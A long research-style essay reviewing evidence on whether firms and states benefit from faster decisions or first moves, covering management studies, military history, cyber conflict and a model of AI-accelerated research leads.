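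The slow firms spent much of their extra time waiting. At Presidential, a year-long debate over an American partner ended only after several opponents had left the company. Omicron's executives agreed on one decision after its main opponent left, and made the next because the board pressed them to. Triumph's executives, by contrast, chose a new strategy and a new product, scheduled three product releases and rewrote the budget in six weeks. A rival that decided instantly would have gained at most six weeks on Triumph, but 18 months on Presidential. People can therefore remove most of a long delay without handing the decision to a machine.

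The fast firms generally did better afterwards, but Eisenhardt calls the evidence on performance "tenuous". Sales were already rising at all four fast firms in 1983–84 and were flat or falling at the four slow ones, so success may have made it easier to decide quickly. Omicron is a slightly better test because it became faster under a new chief executive and then recovered, but he made other changes too.

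Promise's vice president of finance thought no advantage in the industry lasted long, so the only real advantage was moving quickly. That is a reason to keep deciding fast, but not to expect a permanent lead from one early move.

### Larger samples

In 1991, Judge and Miller tested some of these ideas in more than one kind of industry. As Eisenhardt had found, teams that considered many alternatives at once decided faster, and this was true in every setting. But faster deciders performed better only in high-velocity environments like the one Eisenhardt had studied.

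Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000. Firms that made fast strategic decisions went on to have higher growth and profit. Speed was measured first, so the later profits can't have caused it. However, as Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020) note in *Deciding Fast*, Baum and Wally used hypothetical choices, and executives may decide faster when no real money is at stake.

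Shepherd and colleagues also cite two studies with less favourable results for speed. Forbes (2005) found that new firms that made fast strategic decisions were less likely to survive. Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) described a "speed trap" at one firm, which made decisions faster and faster until it went bankrupt. A single case can't show how common this is, and another firm, Neutron, went bankrupt after spending a year on one decision.

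Forbes's result is harder to dismiss, because a survey of existing firms could miss the effect he found. Suppose that 60 of 100 fast-deciding start-ups survive and earn 10 each, while 80 of 100 slow ones survive and earn 8 each. A researcher who surveyed only the survivors would conclude that faster firms perform better. But if the failures earned nothing, the average across all 100 start-ups in each group is 6 for the fast ones and 6.4 for the slow ones. Survivorship bias can therefore exaggerate the benefits of deciding fast, as it can the benefits of being a pioneer.

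### When fast decisions are worse ones

Shepherd and colleagues suspected that earlier studies disagreed because they accounted only for how quickly an industry changed. They added a second condition, munificence, which describes whether the environment is rich in resources and opportunities or so hostile that one mistake could ruin a company.

The study covered one recent strategic decision at each of 117 British firms with 50 to 489 employees. Nearly half of the decisions concerned marketing, including new products, and the rest involved acquisitions, reorganisations or capital equipment. At each firm, one senior manager rated the speed of the decision and described the environment, and another rated how well the decision had turned out. Using two raters prevented one person's enthusiasm from raising both ratings.

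Speed by itself had no statistically significant effect on decision quality and explained only about 1% of the variation. Its effect depended on the environment. Speed had statistically significant interactions with dynamism, or how unpredictable and unstable the environment was (0.18), and with munificence (0.24).

In an average environment, the estimated effect of speed was only about 0.08, in standardised units. The interaction of 0.24 implies that this effect grows by 0.24 with each standard deviation of munificence. The effect would be roughly 0.32 when munificence is one standard deviation above average and roughly −0.16 when it is one below, so although speed improves decisions in a rich environment, it may harm them in a hostile one.

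Shepherd and colleagues also found a three-way interaction of 0.23, which means dynamism strengthens the contrast between rich and hostile environments. They calculated the effect of speed in seven combinations of conditions. In the table, a t value above about 2 or below about -2 would be unusual if speed had no effect.

| Dynamism | Munificence | t value | Effect of faster decisions on quality |
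|---|---|---|---|
| High | High (resource-rich) | 4.02 | Better |
| High | Average | 2.08 | Better |
| Average | High | 2.35 | Better |
| Low | High | −1.78 | No clear effect |
| Low | Low (hostile) | 0.87 | No clear effect |
| Average | Low | −1.31 | No clear effect |
| High | Low | −2.23 | Worse |

To explain the contrast, Shepherd and colleagues argue that a firm in a rich environment can afford to correct a bad decision, and its rivals have opportunities of their own to pursue. In a hostile environment, rivals quickly imitate a successful move, and the firm may lack the money to recover from a failed one.

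A human-run firm facing much cheaper and faster AI-run competitors would probably find its environment both hostile and unpredictable, and in those conditions faster decisions in the British sample were worse. Such a firm shouldn't assume it needs to rush its largest decisions. Careful decisions might still not save it, since the managers rated the quality of single decisions and not whether the company survived.

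The result also needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If there were no real effect, a result this strong would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but Shepherd and colleagues tested seven combinations, which makes a chance finding more likely. Their measure of munificence also partly reflects the firm's own strength, since one question asked whether the company could control its environment or was at its mercy. Strong companies may be able to decide quickly without hurting their performance, wherever they operate.

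*Comprehensive vs. Speed* (2025), a study of 501 acquisitions by large and medium-sized listed American companies, partly supports these findings. It compared how quickly each buyer completed due diligence, the checks made before a purchase, with how the buyer's share price responded. Returns were highest at a moderate speed and lower when buyers went much faster or slower. The best speed depended on how complex and how dynamic the industry was, but not on munificence, the condition that mattered most in the British study. Share prices reflect what investors expected, though, not how the takeovers worked out.

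### How large is the average effect?

In *Fast or Slow?* (2025), Kolev, Dykes and colleagues combined 239 results from 127 studies. They found average effects on firm performance of 0.21 for decision speed, 0.22 for implementation speed and 0.10 for response speed. The effects varied with the context and the researchers' methods, so no single figure applies to every firm.

The effects are almost certainly correlations, because Kolev asked other researchers in *Request for papers on organizational speed* for correlations between speed and measures such as return on assets, sales growth and project success. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation the two measures have in common.

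| Kind of speed | Correlation with performance | Shared variation | How often the faster of two firms would perform better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 0.21 | 4.4% | 57% |
| Implementation | 0.22 | 4.8% | 57% |
| Response | 0.10 | 1.0% | 53% |

The last column assumes that speed and performance both follow a bell curve. If speed made no difference, the faster firm would perform better half the time. An improvement of seven percentage points on that is worth having, but a firm with a slow board could easily outperform a rival with a fast one. About 96% of the variation in performance reflects other things, including price, products, luck and measurement error.

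Small advantages can build up, so 4% might understate what speed is worth over many years. The correlation already includes some of this build-up, though, because these studies usually compare a firm's general speed with its results over a period, and those results reflect many decisions.

Decision speed and implementation speed have practically equal effects on performance. This suggests that a firm that deliberates slowly could instead carry out its decisions faster, as some builders of gas terminals did, and gain about as much. Response speed has a smaller effect, which is relevant to the worry that AI-run rivals could copy a competitor almost immediately. Among the firms studied, those that respond fastest have only a slight advantage.

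*Knowledge Problems and Entrepreneurial Strategy* (Jin, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, includes a meta-analysis of 141 correlations from 55 studies covering 11,454 firms. Performance had a correlation of 0.21 with decision speed and 0.34 with decision comprehensiveness, which is how extensively people search for options and analyse them. The figure for speed is reassuringly close to Kolev and colleagues', but the two reviews probably drew on many of the same studies.

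The standard errors were 0.06 for speed and 0.05 for comprehensiveness, so the true correlation for speed plausibly lies between about 0.09 and 0.33. The gap between speed and comprehensiveness is about 1.7 times its standard error, slightly too small to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Still, these results do not support the idea that a firm should give up careful analysis to decide sooner.

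Jin also separated fast-changing industries from unpredictable ones. In fast-changing industries, speed had a 0.18 correlation with performance, which was borderline statistically significant. In unpredictable industries, Jin detected no benefit from speed, but comprehensiveness was more valuable than in fast-changing ones. Jin cautions that these comparisons are less secure than the overall averages because few of the original studies measured the two conditions separately.

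### Does speed cause the better results?

In many of these studies, executives rated how fast they had been. Shepherd and colleagues, for example, asked managers whether their team had taken "too long" compared with its rivals. A manager whose project failed is more likely to agree with that than one whose project succeeded, even if both took six months. Eisenhardt's timelines are less vulnerable to this bias, because she asked when events happened.

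If the same person rates both speed and performance, a generally positive attitude can also create a correlation between them. Shepherd and colleagues avoided this by asking two people, and found a correlation of only 0.13 between speed and decision quality. The difference between 0.13 and 0.21 could easily be due to chance, and decision quality isn't the same as firm performance.

Inaccurate ratings can also make a real effect look smaller. If the true correlation were 0.30 and both measures had a reliability of 0.7, researchers would observe a correlation of 0.21. Jin's estimate of about 0.21 is already corrected for this kind of error, so poor measurement is unlikely to be hiding a very large benefit.

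A more serious problem is that good firms may simply decide faster. Wally and Baum (1994), in *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making*, studied 151 firms and found that chief executives made faster decisions if they had greater cognitive ability, used intuition, tolerated risk or were inclined to act. An able chief executive probably helps a company in many ways besides deciding quickly. This is a version of the selection problem in research on pioneers.

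If ability alone explained the 0.21 correlation between speed and performance, its own correlations with the two would have to multiply to 0.21. They could both be about 0.46, for example, but that is a lot to expect of one trait. If both were 0.3, ability would account for 0.09, less than half of the link. Several hidden causes like this could together explain most of it.

Baum and Wally's four-year design doesn't solve this problem, because an able chief executive in 1996 was probably still able in 2000. Money could have a similar effect. Shepherd and colleagues suggest that firms with spare resources can speed up a careful decision by hiring consultants and paying for feasibility studies. They add that spare resources also allow firms to wait and see, so wealth might make a company either faster or slower.

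Dykes and colleagues define organisational speed as a capability, which suggests that a firm that merely hurries may not benefit, as in the oil and gas studies. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (2017) cites laboratory research in which time pressure often harmed the process and the outcome of decisions. Unlike Zap's executives, people in a laboratory can't spend years getting to know a business before they have to decide quickly.

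Publication bias may inflate the average too, since researchers find it easier to publish a clear effect than none. Kolev's request for unpublished studies should have reduced this bias, but many researchers never write up disappointing results. If 30 missing studies had found an average effect of zero, adding them to the 127 would lower the average from 0.21 to 0.17, counting all studies equally. Halving the original average would take 127 such studies in total. Publication bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

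*Consequences of new product development speed*, a meta-analysis on a related kind of speed, found that faster development generally went with more successful products. But the link weakened or disappeared depending on how researchers designed their studies and where they carried them out.

Studies of decision speed would be more reliable if they counted days instead of asking for opinions. According to Mendoza College of Business, one recent study did this by recording how long new chief executives took to announce their first large strategic move. Financial analysts' reactions to speed depended on the circumstances in which the executive had taken over. An even better test would give randomly chosen management teams a shorter deadline for real decisions, but few companies would agree to that.

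Until someone runs such a test, the most reasonable reading is that deciding faster helps a little on average, though somewhat less than the correlation of 0.21 suggests. Some of the link probably comes from better managers and flattering self-reports.

### Faster without thinking less

Even if speed helps, firms don't have to cut deliberation to get it. In Shepherd and colleagues' British sample, the correlation between the speed of a decision and the thoroughness of the analysis behind it was only 0.01, so managers who searched widely for information and commissioned feasibility studies were no slower than those who didn't. Thoroughness was also much more strongly linked to the quality of the decision (0.35) than speed was.

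*Fast and high-quality decision-making*, by Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, uses the same 117 decisions and six interviews with top managers to argue that executives who work closely together decide both faster and better. If everyone has the same information from the start, the team spends less time on office politics and on explaining the problem. Presidential's executives could perhaps have saved months this way without examining their options any less carefully.

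Some kinds of analysis are also worth more than others. Jin found that generating and comparing many possible courses of action was strongly linked to better performance in unpredictable industries, while extensive research into the market outside the firm had no detectable benefit there. Zap and Omicron differed in a similar way. Zap's executives compared four ways of raising money in three months, while Omicron's six-month forecast did little to settle its strategy. A firm that wants to save time could start by dropping long forecasts of unpredictable events.

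Even if faster decisions improve performance on average, more speed isn't always better. Suppose a decision scores 100 if a firm takes three months over it, and loses points equal to the square of the number of months above or below three. A firm that takes six months scores 91, and one that takes nine scores 64. If every firm in a sample took between three and 12 months, researchers would find that faster firms always did better. But a firm that cut its deliberation from three months to nothing would drop from 100 to 91, the same score as a firm that takes six months.

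These numbers are invented, but the takeover study found a curve of this general shape. It is therefore uncertain how far the results for human-run firms extend to a rival that decides in minutes. AI might also move the best point on the curve by making thorough analysis quicker. Jin expects AI to let firms combine speed with comprehensiveness, because it can process large amounts of data much faster and at an affordable cost.

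## Do states gain a lasting advantage by moving first or deciding faster?

States sometimes gain by moving first, but the gain has seldom lasted. The evidence for this is much thinner than for firms, because researchers can compare thousands of companies but fewer than a hundred large wars since 1815, a handful of major weapons and three industrial revolutions.

"Moving first" can also mean several things, and the evidence differs for each. A state might adopt a new weapon early, build its economy on a new technology before others do, or strike first in a war.

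### Adopting a weapon early

The country that pioneers a weapon doesn't always gain the most from it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies had done more to reorganise their fleets around aircraft.

Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and armed forces that can change how they recruit, train and fight. Other rich states can soon match the pioneer if a weapon is costly but fits the way their forces already operate. The pioneer keeps its lead for longer when the weapon demands a new kind of military, because even a rich rival may need years to use it well.

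Part of the statistical support for this theory is in dispute. Horowitz also applied it to suicide terrorism, which costs little but is hard for some groups to adopt. In an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli replied that when they correct problems in the research design, the results no longer support the theory. They accept that organisation matters for military innovations in general, and had earlier found that it limits the spread of drone warfare.

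Recent work on military AI points to similar obstacles. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) argues that institutions, rather than technology, are holding back American use of military AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects that a major war with China would create the political will to shorten reviews and win over commanders at every level. But these changes might come too late to help, and some industrial problems would remain. For example, the United States would need substitutes for Chinese components to mass-produce autonomous drones.

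### How long rivals take to copy

A pioneer's lead also depends on how hard its weapon is to copy. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares two attempts at copying, a century apart.

In 1906 the British navy commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship with the firepower of two or three older ones. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy reacted slowly. It had known about plans for battleships armed only with big guns since 1903, but German yards kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905. Germany still matched the British ships within three to five years. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shots hit their targets, compared with 2.3% of German ones. Britain's fleet was still stronger because it had more ships, with 28 dreadnought battleships at Jutland to Germany's 16.

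China had far more money and foreign technology than imperial Germany, but it had a much harder time copying the F-22, the stealth fighter that the United States commissioned in 2005. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from American servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs for stealth fighters. Yet Gilli and Gilli judged that China's fighter was still inferior to the American one 20 years after China's programme began.

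They attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and any of them may interfere with others. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such mistakes is tacit, meaning engineers learn it by experience and can't fully write it down. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a later American fighter, so a spy who recruited one of them would learn only a fraction of what they knew.

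Mauro Gilli disputes the view of some political scientists that a determined state can always catch up. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, he says that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. The problem seems to have persisted. Girishankar (2026) notes that China made advances in AI, robotics and quantum computing in 2025 but still couldn't produce a certified jet engine.

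These two cases suggest that a lead in a very complex technology can last for decades, but they are too few to establish a trend. The American lead came from long experience, not from deciding a few months sooner. Germany's navy lost at least two years to poor decisions and recovered because the technology of the time was easy to copy. A state that wasted two years on a modern fighter programme would presumably find it harder to catch up.

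A rival can also counter a weapon without copying it. Gady points out that an American aircraft carrier costs over $13 billion, while a long-range anti-ship missile costs at most a little over $1 million. Gilli replies that expensive weapons also force opponents to spend heavily on defences, and that China is building its own carriers.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is a recent example of what cheap weapons can do. According to *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, while Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in 39 days. When the article appeared in June, Iran still controlled the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States had not achieved its objectives despite being far more powerful. In 2019 Mauro Gilli said the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded away,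 so his doubts about drones now look weaker than his account of jet engines.

Military AI could follow either pattern. Horowitz (2018) compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which have many uses, rather than to a particular weapon. He thought private companies' leading role in AI might spread its military uses quickly and limit first-mover advantages. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) similarly argues that large commercial markets increasingly determine military strength, and that the United States has fallen far behind in several of them, including drones and robots. But if military AI needs secret data and years of integration with complex weapons, its pioneers could keep a lead for much longer.

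### What the nuclear monopoly delivered

The atomic bomb gave the United States perhaps the clearest military head start of any state. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years, no other state had a weapon that could destroy a city.

The atomic bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much. It gave the United States far less leverage over the Soviet Union. During the four years when only the United States had the bomb, Soviet-backed governments tightened their hold on eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia and Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The bomb may have deterred worse Soviet actions, but this is hard to prove. The Soviet Union then built its own bomb, with help from spies.

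One explanation is that American leaders chose not to exploit their nuclear lead. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, they never seriously considered preventive war, and the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. The lead was also smaller than it looked, because the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948.

A four-year head start was therefore not decisive by itself. The leader also needed enough weapons to win and the will to use them before its rival caught up. An AI-run state might not share the Americans' scruples, so this one case is only limited reassurance, but such a state would still have to turn a technical lead into usable force.

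### Economic power

Over longer periods, a country's military strength depends on its economy. A common view is that great powers rise by dominating innovation in a few leading sectors, such as textiles or chemicals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* compares this theory to a sprint, in which the country that pioneers a technology pulls ahead.

Jeffrey Ding rejects it in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that what matters is how widely a country uses a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and has applications in most industries. Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions:

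| Period | Where the leading-sector view looks | What Ding thinks mattered |
|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain's textiles and steam engines | Britain spread mechanisation across many industries |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Germany's chemical industry | The United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts |
| Late twentieth century | Japan's consumer electronics | The United States spread computers more widely and quickly |

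Japan is the most useful case for telling the theories apart. It led in several important sectors, so under the leading-sector view it should have overtaken the United States, but it didn't. Ding attributes these outcomes mainly to education and training. For example, Germany had star scientists, but the United States was better at applying basic chemical processes across its industries.

Ding debates his book with critics in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Drezner agrees that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but complains that nobody can identify a general-purpose technology in advance. David Kang thinks Japan failed to catch up because it had far fewer people and avoided economic reform. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because its economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the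 early 1990s. By the same measure, China's is now about 65%.

Defenders of the leading-sector view could argue that a country with an early monopoly is also well placed to spread the technology at home. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise this possibility but consider Japan strong evidence against it. Even so, only one case clearly counts against the theory that pioneering matters most, and Germany's strength in chemicals did help make it a great power.

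If Ding is right, a short head start matters little, because a general-purpose technology takes decades to raise productivity. Suppose one country spreads a technology through its economy at a steady rate over 40 years. Another starts two years later but needs only 30 years. The second country catches up eight years after the first began, when the technology has reached a fifth of each economy, and stays ahead until the first country finishes.

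AI might spread faster than earlier technologies. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and its ability to replicate itself could become the main driver of its spread. A country that used AI to install AI could then gain a large advantage from faster implementation, even if people chose the policy.

### Do states that attack first win?

States that start wars win about half of them. Lindley and Schildkraut examined 79 large wars between states and found that the side that started the war won 55% of the time. The rate has fallen over time:

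| Period | Wars | Won by the state that started the war |
|---|---|---|
| 1815–1991 | 79 | 55% |
| Since 1900 | 47 | 43% |
| Since 1945 | 23 | 33% |

These figures imply that attackers won a little over 70% of the wars before 1900. The decline looks large, but the sample includes only 23 wars since 1945. If those wars resemble random draws, the true rate for the period could be anywhere from about 15% to 55%.

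Attackers' win rates don't show what attacking first is worth, because states choose which wars to start. Suppose the stronger side wins 70% of wars no matter who begins them, and three-quarters of attackers are the stronger side. Attackers would then win 60% of wars even if striking first gave no advantage. Win rates also leave out the cases in which a threatened state gave in without a fight.

In *Democracies at War*, Reiter and Stam suggest that states benefit greatly from choosing their wars carefully. They found that democracies win about 80% of the wars they fight, and they give two reasons. Elected leaders expect voters to punish them for a defeat, so they start only wars they are likely to win. Democratic societies also value individuality, so their soldiers show more initiative in combat.

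This result bears on deliberation because democratic governments usually need more people's consent before they go to war. Critics have long seen that as a weakness. In *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, Reiter recalls mistaken fears that the Western democracies couldn't stand up to Nazi Germany and, later, that they would lose to the Soviet Union. But the statistical finding is contested, because democracies are no longer significantly more likely to win if draws count as a possible outcome. Democracies have also tended to be rich and to have strong allies, so their record can't show that deliberation itself made them more likely to win.

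Speed should matter most when two states are on the brink of war and each believes it would gain by striking first. A war is pre-emptive if a state starts it because it expects to be attacked very soon. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars among 67 wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Of the states that struck first, Germany lost, China fought to a stalemate and Israel won in six days.

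Israel's 1967 victory is good evidence that a few hours can decide a war, since its aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground on the first morning. Even so, war has rarely followed when a government had only days to choose between attacking and being attacked.

Preventive wars, in which a state attacks because it fears that an enemy will become too strong in the years ahead, are more common. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* counts both kinds together and estimates that they make up 29% of the 79 major wars since Napoleon. Their share rose from 15–18% before 1900 to 30–39% after 1945. The two counts use different definitions, but together they suggest that most of these wars were preventive. A government that fears a slow shift in power usually has months or years to deliberate.

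### Boyd's decision cycle

The best-known argument for deciding faster than an enemy comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist. Boyd described combat as a repeated cycle of four steps: observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. The side that completes the cycle faster can act again before the other has responded to its last move. The slower side then reacts to a situation that no longer exists, and its confusion grows with each cycle.

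Boyd drew partly on air combat in the Korean War. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could climb faster and fly higher than the American F-86, but American pilots shot down more aircraft than they lost. Boyd thought the F-86's better visibility and more responsive controls let its pilots see changes and react to them sooner. The American pilots were also often better trained, so the aircraft may explain only part of their success.

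He later extended the idea from dogfights to whole wars. The 1991 Gulf War, in which the ground fighting lasted about 100 hours, seems to fit it well. Military Strategy Magazine describes how precision weapons disabled Iraq's command system while satellite navigation let American tanks cross the desert and surprise the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force.

At the strategic level, however, Iraq moved first. It invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and took the country in about two days. The United States and its allies then spent more than five months gathering troops and diplomatic support before they attacked. They still won, and their slow preparation probably made the quick victory possible.

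Germany's campaigns in the Second World War had similarly mixed results. Its fast-moving armies defeated France in six weeks in 1940. The following year they surprised the Soviet Union and advanced hundreds of miles, but the Soviets had enough land, people and factories to survive the losses and eventually win. Japan made conquests for about six months after its surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, but the United States could also absorb its early losses, and Japan was defeated.

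These examples don't refute Boyd, because he put great weight on orientation, and a commander who misunderstands the situation gains nothing by acting on the mistake sooner. But decision cycles are hard to measure after a war, so the case for his theory above the tactical level depends on examples like these rather than on comparisons across many wars. A faster cycle clearly helps in a dogfight, but in a long war resources and sound judgement have often mattered more.

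### Fast tactics and slow strategy in cyber conflict

Cyber conflict might seem to be an exception, since attacks travel at network speed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects arguments from earlier research and considers how AI would change each one. Its conclusions, which Lohn calls preliminary, are reasoned forecasts rather than measurements.

Many cyber tactics, such as scanning a network or downloading malicious software, are already so quick that AI can't speed them up much. Large AI models are slow compared with ordinary software, and attackers sometimes have to slow down to avoid detection. AI would save more time on tasks that take people days or weeks, such as finding a vulnerability or writing a patch.

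Whole operations are much slower than the individual tactics in them because people have to weigh legal, diplomatic and technical concerns, and different agencies have to agree. Lohn expects that to continue for as long as people want control over whoever acts for them, human or machine. Delegating decisions to AI would remove some of the delay, but perhaps not all. The people affected often want different things and haven't said what, so even a superhuman system might have to find out before acting.

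The speed of strategy in cyber conflict therefore depends largely on how much a government is willing to delegate and how much risk it will accept. A reckless human government may move faster than a cautious AI-run one.

### When second best isn't enough

A short lead could matter more for security than in ordinary markets. Jason Furman made this exception when he told Sweet that the second-best system may not work in cybersecurity and military espionage. A defender needs a system good enough to stop a particular attacker.

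Suppose two countries use software with the same 100 hidden flaws. One country's AI system finds 95 of them, and the other's finds 90 of those 95. If each country repairs every flaw it finds, this five-point difference in ability leaves the leader with five flaws it can attack through and the follower with none.

That result depends on the weaker system finding nothing that the stronger one misses. If each finds some flaws that the other doesn't, both countries can still attack. The advantage also ends when the follower's system improves enough to find the remaining five. If the follower is a few months behind, as AI companies' competitors often are, the leader has to use its advantage within those months. It might steal secrets or hide software in the follower's networks that keeps working after the original flaws are fixed.

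Furman doesn't think the AI race between the United States and China has a finish line. He expects each country to learn from and copy the other's discoveries, so the race will continue.

### If AI improves AI

Rivals might not catch up by copying if the leader's progress keeps accelerating. For this reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a lead in fully automated AI research might last indefinitely. At 100 times human pace, a three-month lead would equal 25 years of human research.

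That comparison can mislead, because the follower would complete its own 25 years of research in the next three months. The more important question is whether the gap in ability grows or shrinks, and a simple model can show what this depends on. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that the pace of research is proportional to their ability. Their ability is in turn proportional to *Kʳ*, where *K* is the total research done so far and *r* measures how strongly ability rises with research. Doubling the total research would double ability if *r* is 1 and quadruple it if *r* is 2.

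The table compares a leader with an identical follower that starts three months later. In each case the systems' ability initially grows by 10% a month. Each number is how many times more able the leader's systems are than the follower's.

| Months since the leader started | *r* = ½ | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.56 |
| 14 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| 17 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 4 |
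| 19 | 1.12 | 1.35 | 16 |

If *r* is below 1, the follower gradually catches up in relative terms. If *r* is 1, the leader keeps the same proportional advantage. If *r* is above 1, the leader pulls away, slowly at first and then very quickly. With *r* at 2, a three-month delay makes little difference in the eighth month but looks disastrous by the nineteenth.

In the last column, the model predicts infinite ability in the twentieth month, so it must stop applying before then. Human and AI researchers need chips, electricity and time to run experiments, and the remaining improvements may become harder to find. Once these limits slow the leader, the follower can close the gap again. The lead is then decisive only if the leader has already used it to disable its rival or to secure something the rival can't copy.

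No country has yet had a lead of this kind, so history can't settle the value of *r*. The argument is therefore more speculative than the others about states, but it is also harder to dismiss, because the slow spread of electricity and the history of battleships are weak evidence about a technology that can do its own research.

Even with a high *r*, the delays that matter are in starting or carrying out the automated research. A government could let AI systems do that research at full speed while people deliberated over whether to go to war or sign a treaty. It would fall behind if it spent three months deciding whether to start the research, or if officials had to approve every experiment.

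The leader would also have to turn better AI into power. AI could design new weapons quickly, but building factories, testing the weapons and training forces would take longer, as they did for the atomic bomb. Cyberattacks require much less of this work, so they are the most plausible way to exploit a brief lead.

Rivals would probably not wait while the gap grew. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself predicts that states will threaten or sabotage an AI project that seems likely to give one country control over the others. A government that saw such a project coming would have the classic motive for preventive war and might have only months to act.

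## How much time would AI-run strategy save, and how good is it?

Handing strategy to AI saves little time in a business that needs most of a year to carry out a decision and see the result. The saving matters much more if AI also speeds up everything else. Current AI systems are good at analysis and prediction, but the ones that have run real businesses have generally lost money.

### What removing deliberation saves

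Suppose a company spends six weeks deliberating on a strategy, then 46 weeks carrying it out and learning the result. An identical rival that decides instantly finishes each cycle in 46 weeks instead of 52, so it completes 13% more cycles. If AI cuts the 46 weeks to 10 for both companies, the rival finishes each cycle in 10 weeks instead of 16, so it completes 60% more.

Removing deliberation increases the number of cycles by *d*/*e*, where *d* is the time spent deliberating and *e* is the time everything else takes.

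| Weeks for everything else | Cycles a year with six weeks of deliberation | Cycles a year with none | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 13% |
| 23 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 26% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 60% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 100% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 52 | 600% |

Faster execution is often worth more than instant decisions. A human-run company that still deliberates for six weeks but cuts execution to 10 weeks completes about three times as many cycles as an AI-run rival that decides instantly but takes 46 weeks to execute.

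Companies can also deliberate about their next move while waiting for the results of the last one. If four of the six weeks of deliberation overlap with the wait, removing the other two yields 20% more cycles in the faster business, not 60%.

Some delays don't depend on who makes the decision. Concrete takes time to set, a planning authority takes time to process permit applications, and a company with three years left on a supply contract has to honour it or pay to leave. Customers' habits change slowly too. An insurer like the one BCG imagines could revise its strategy every week, but a customer who renews once a year may not notice until the next renewal. If 30 of the 46 weeks consist of such delays and AI does everything else instantly, removing six weeks of human deliberation shortens the cycle from 36 weeks to 30, which allows 20% more cycles in the same period.

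AI can't yet do all of the remaining work either. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, though they could save time for staff who check their output.

Extra cycles help only if the decisions are good enough. If the gains from each cycle simply add up, six weeks of deliberation are worthwhile when they make each cycle at least 13% more valuable in the slow business, or at least 60% in the fast one. A human-run company in a slow business can therefore keep up with an AI-run rival by making only slightly better decisions.

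### Experiments up to 2024

The first experiments used models that are now obsolete. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) picked ten business plans from 309 applications to a European start-up accelerator, five accepted and five rejected, and had GPT-3.5 produce its own version of each. Allen and McDonald report in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) that evaluators preferred the AI versions by 0.14 standard deviations. This difference is small, since it means a typical AI plan would score higher than about 56% of the human ones.

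Csaszar and his co-authors also had GPT-3.5 judge plans from a start-up competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with those of experienced investors. Both results concern what investors like, so they don't show which companies would have succeeded.

Between February and July 2024, Cambridge researchers compared generative AI with human players in a car industry simulation with 344 participants. The AI did better on profit and market share but coped badly with unpredictable shocks, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). The researchers concluded that AI could improve strategic planning but could not take over a chief executive's full responsibility.

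Allen and McDonald report on an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which those with GPT-4 finished a range of tasks more than 25% faster than those without it, and did them better. On a harder case that involved making sense of messy company data, consultants with GPT-4 also finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right recommendation. If a business's cycle takes 52 weeks, including six weeks of deliberation, cutting the deliberation by a quarter would let it complete only about 3% more cycles, so even a slightly worse decision could cancel the benefit.

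### How later models handle strategy

*Strategic foresight* is the ability to judge uncertain outcomes in advance. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) points out that simulations don't really test this ability, because their designers have already decided which choices succeed. Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde instead asked AI systems and people to predict the results of 30 live crowdfunding projects for technology ventures. The AI predictions were better, according to the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*.

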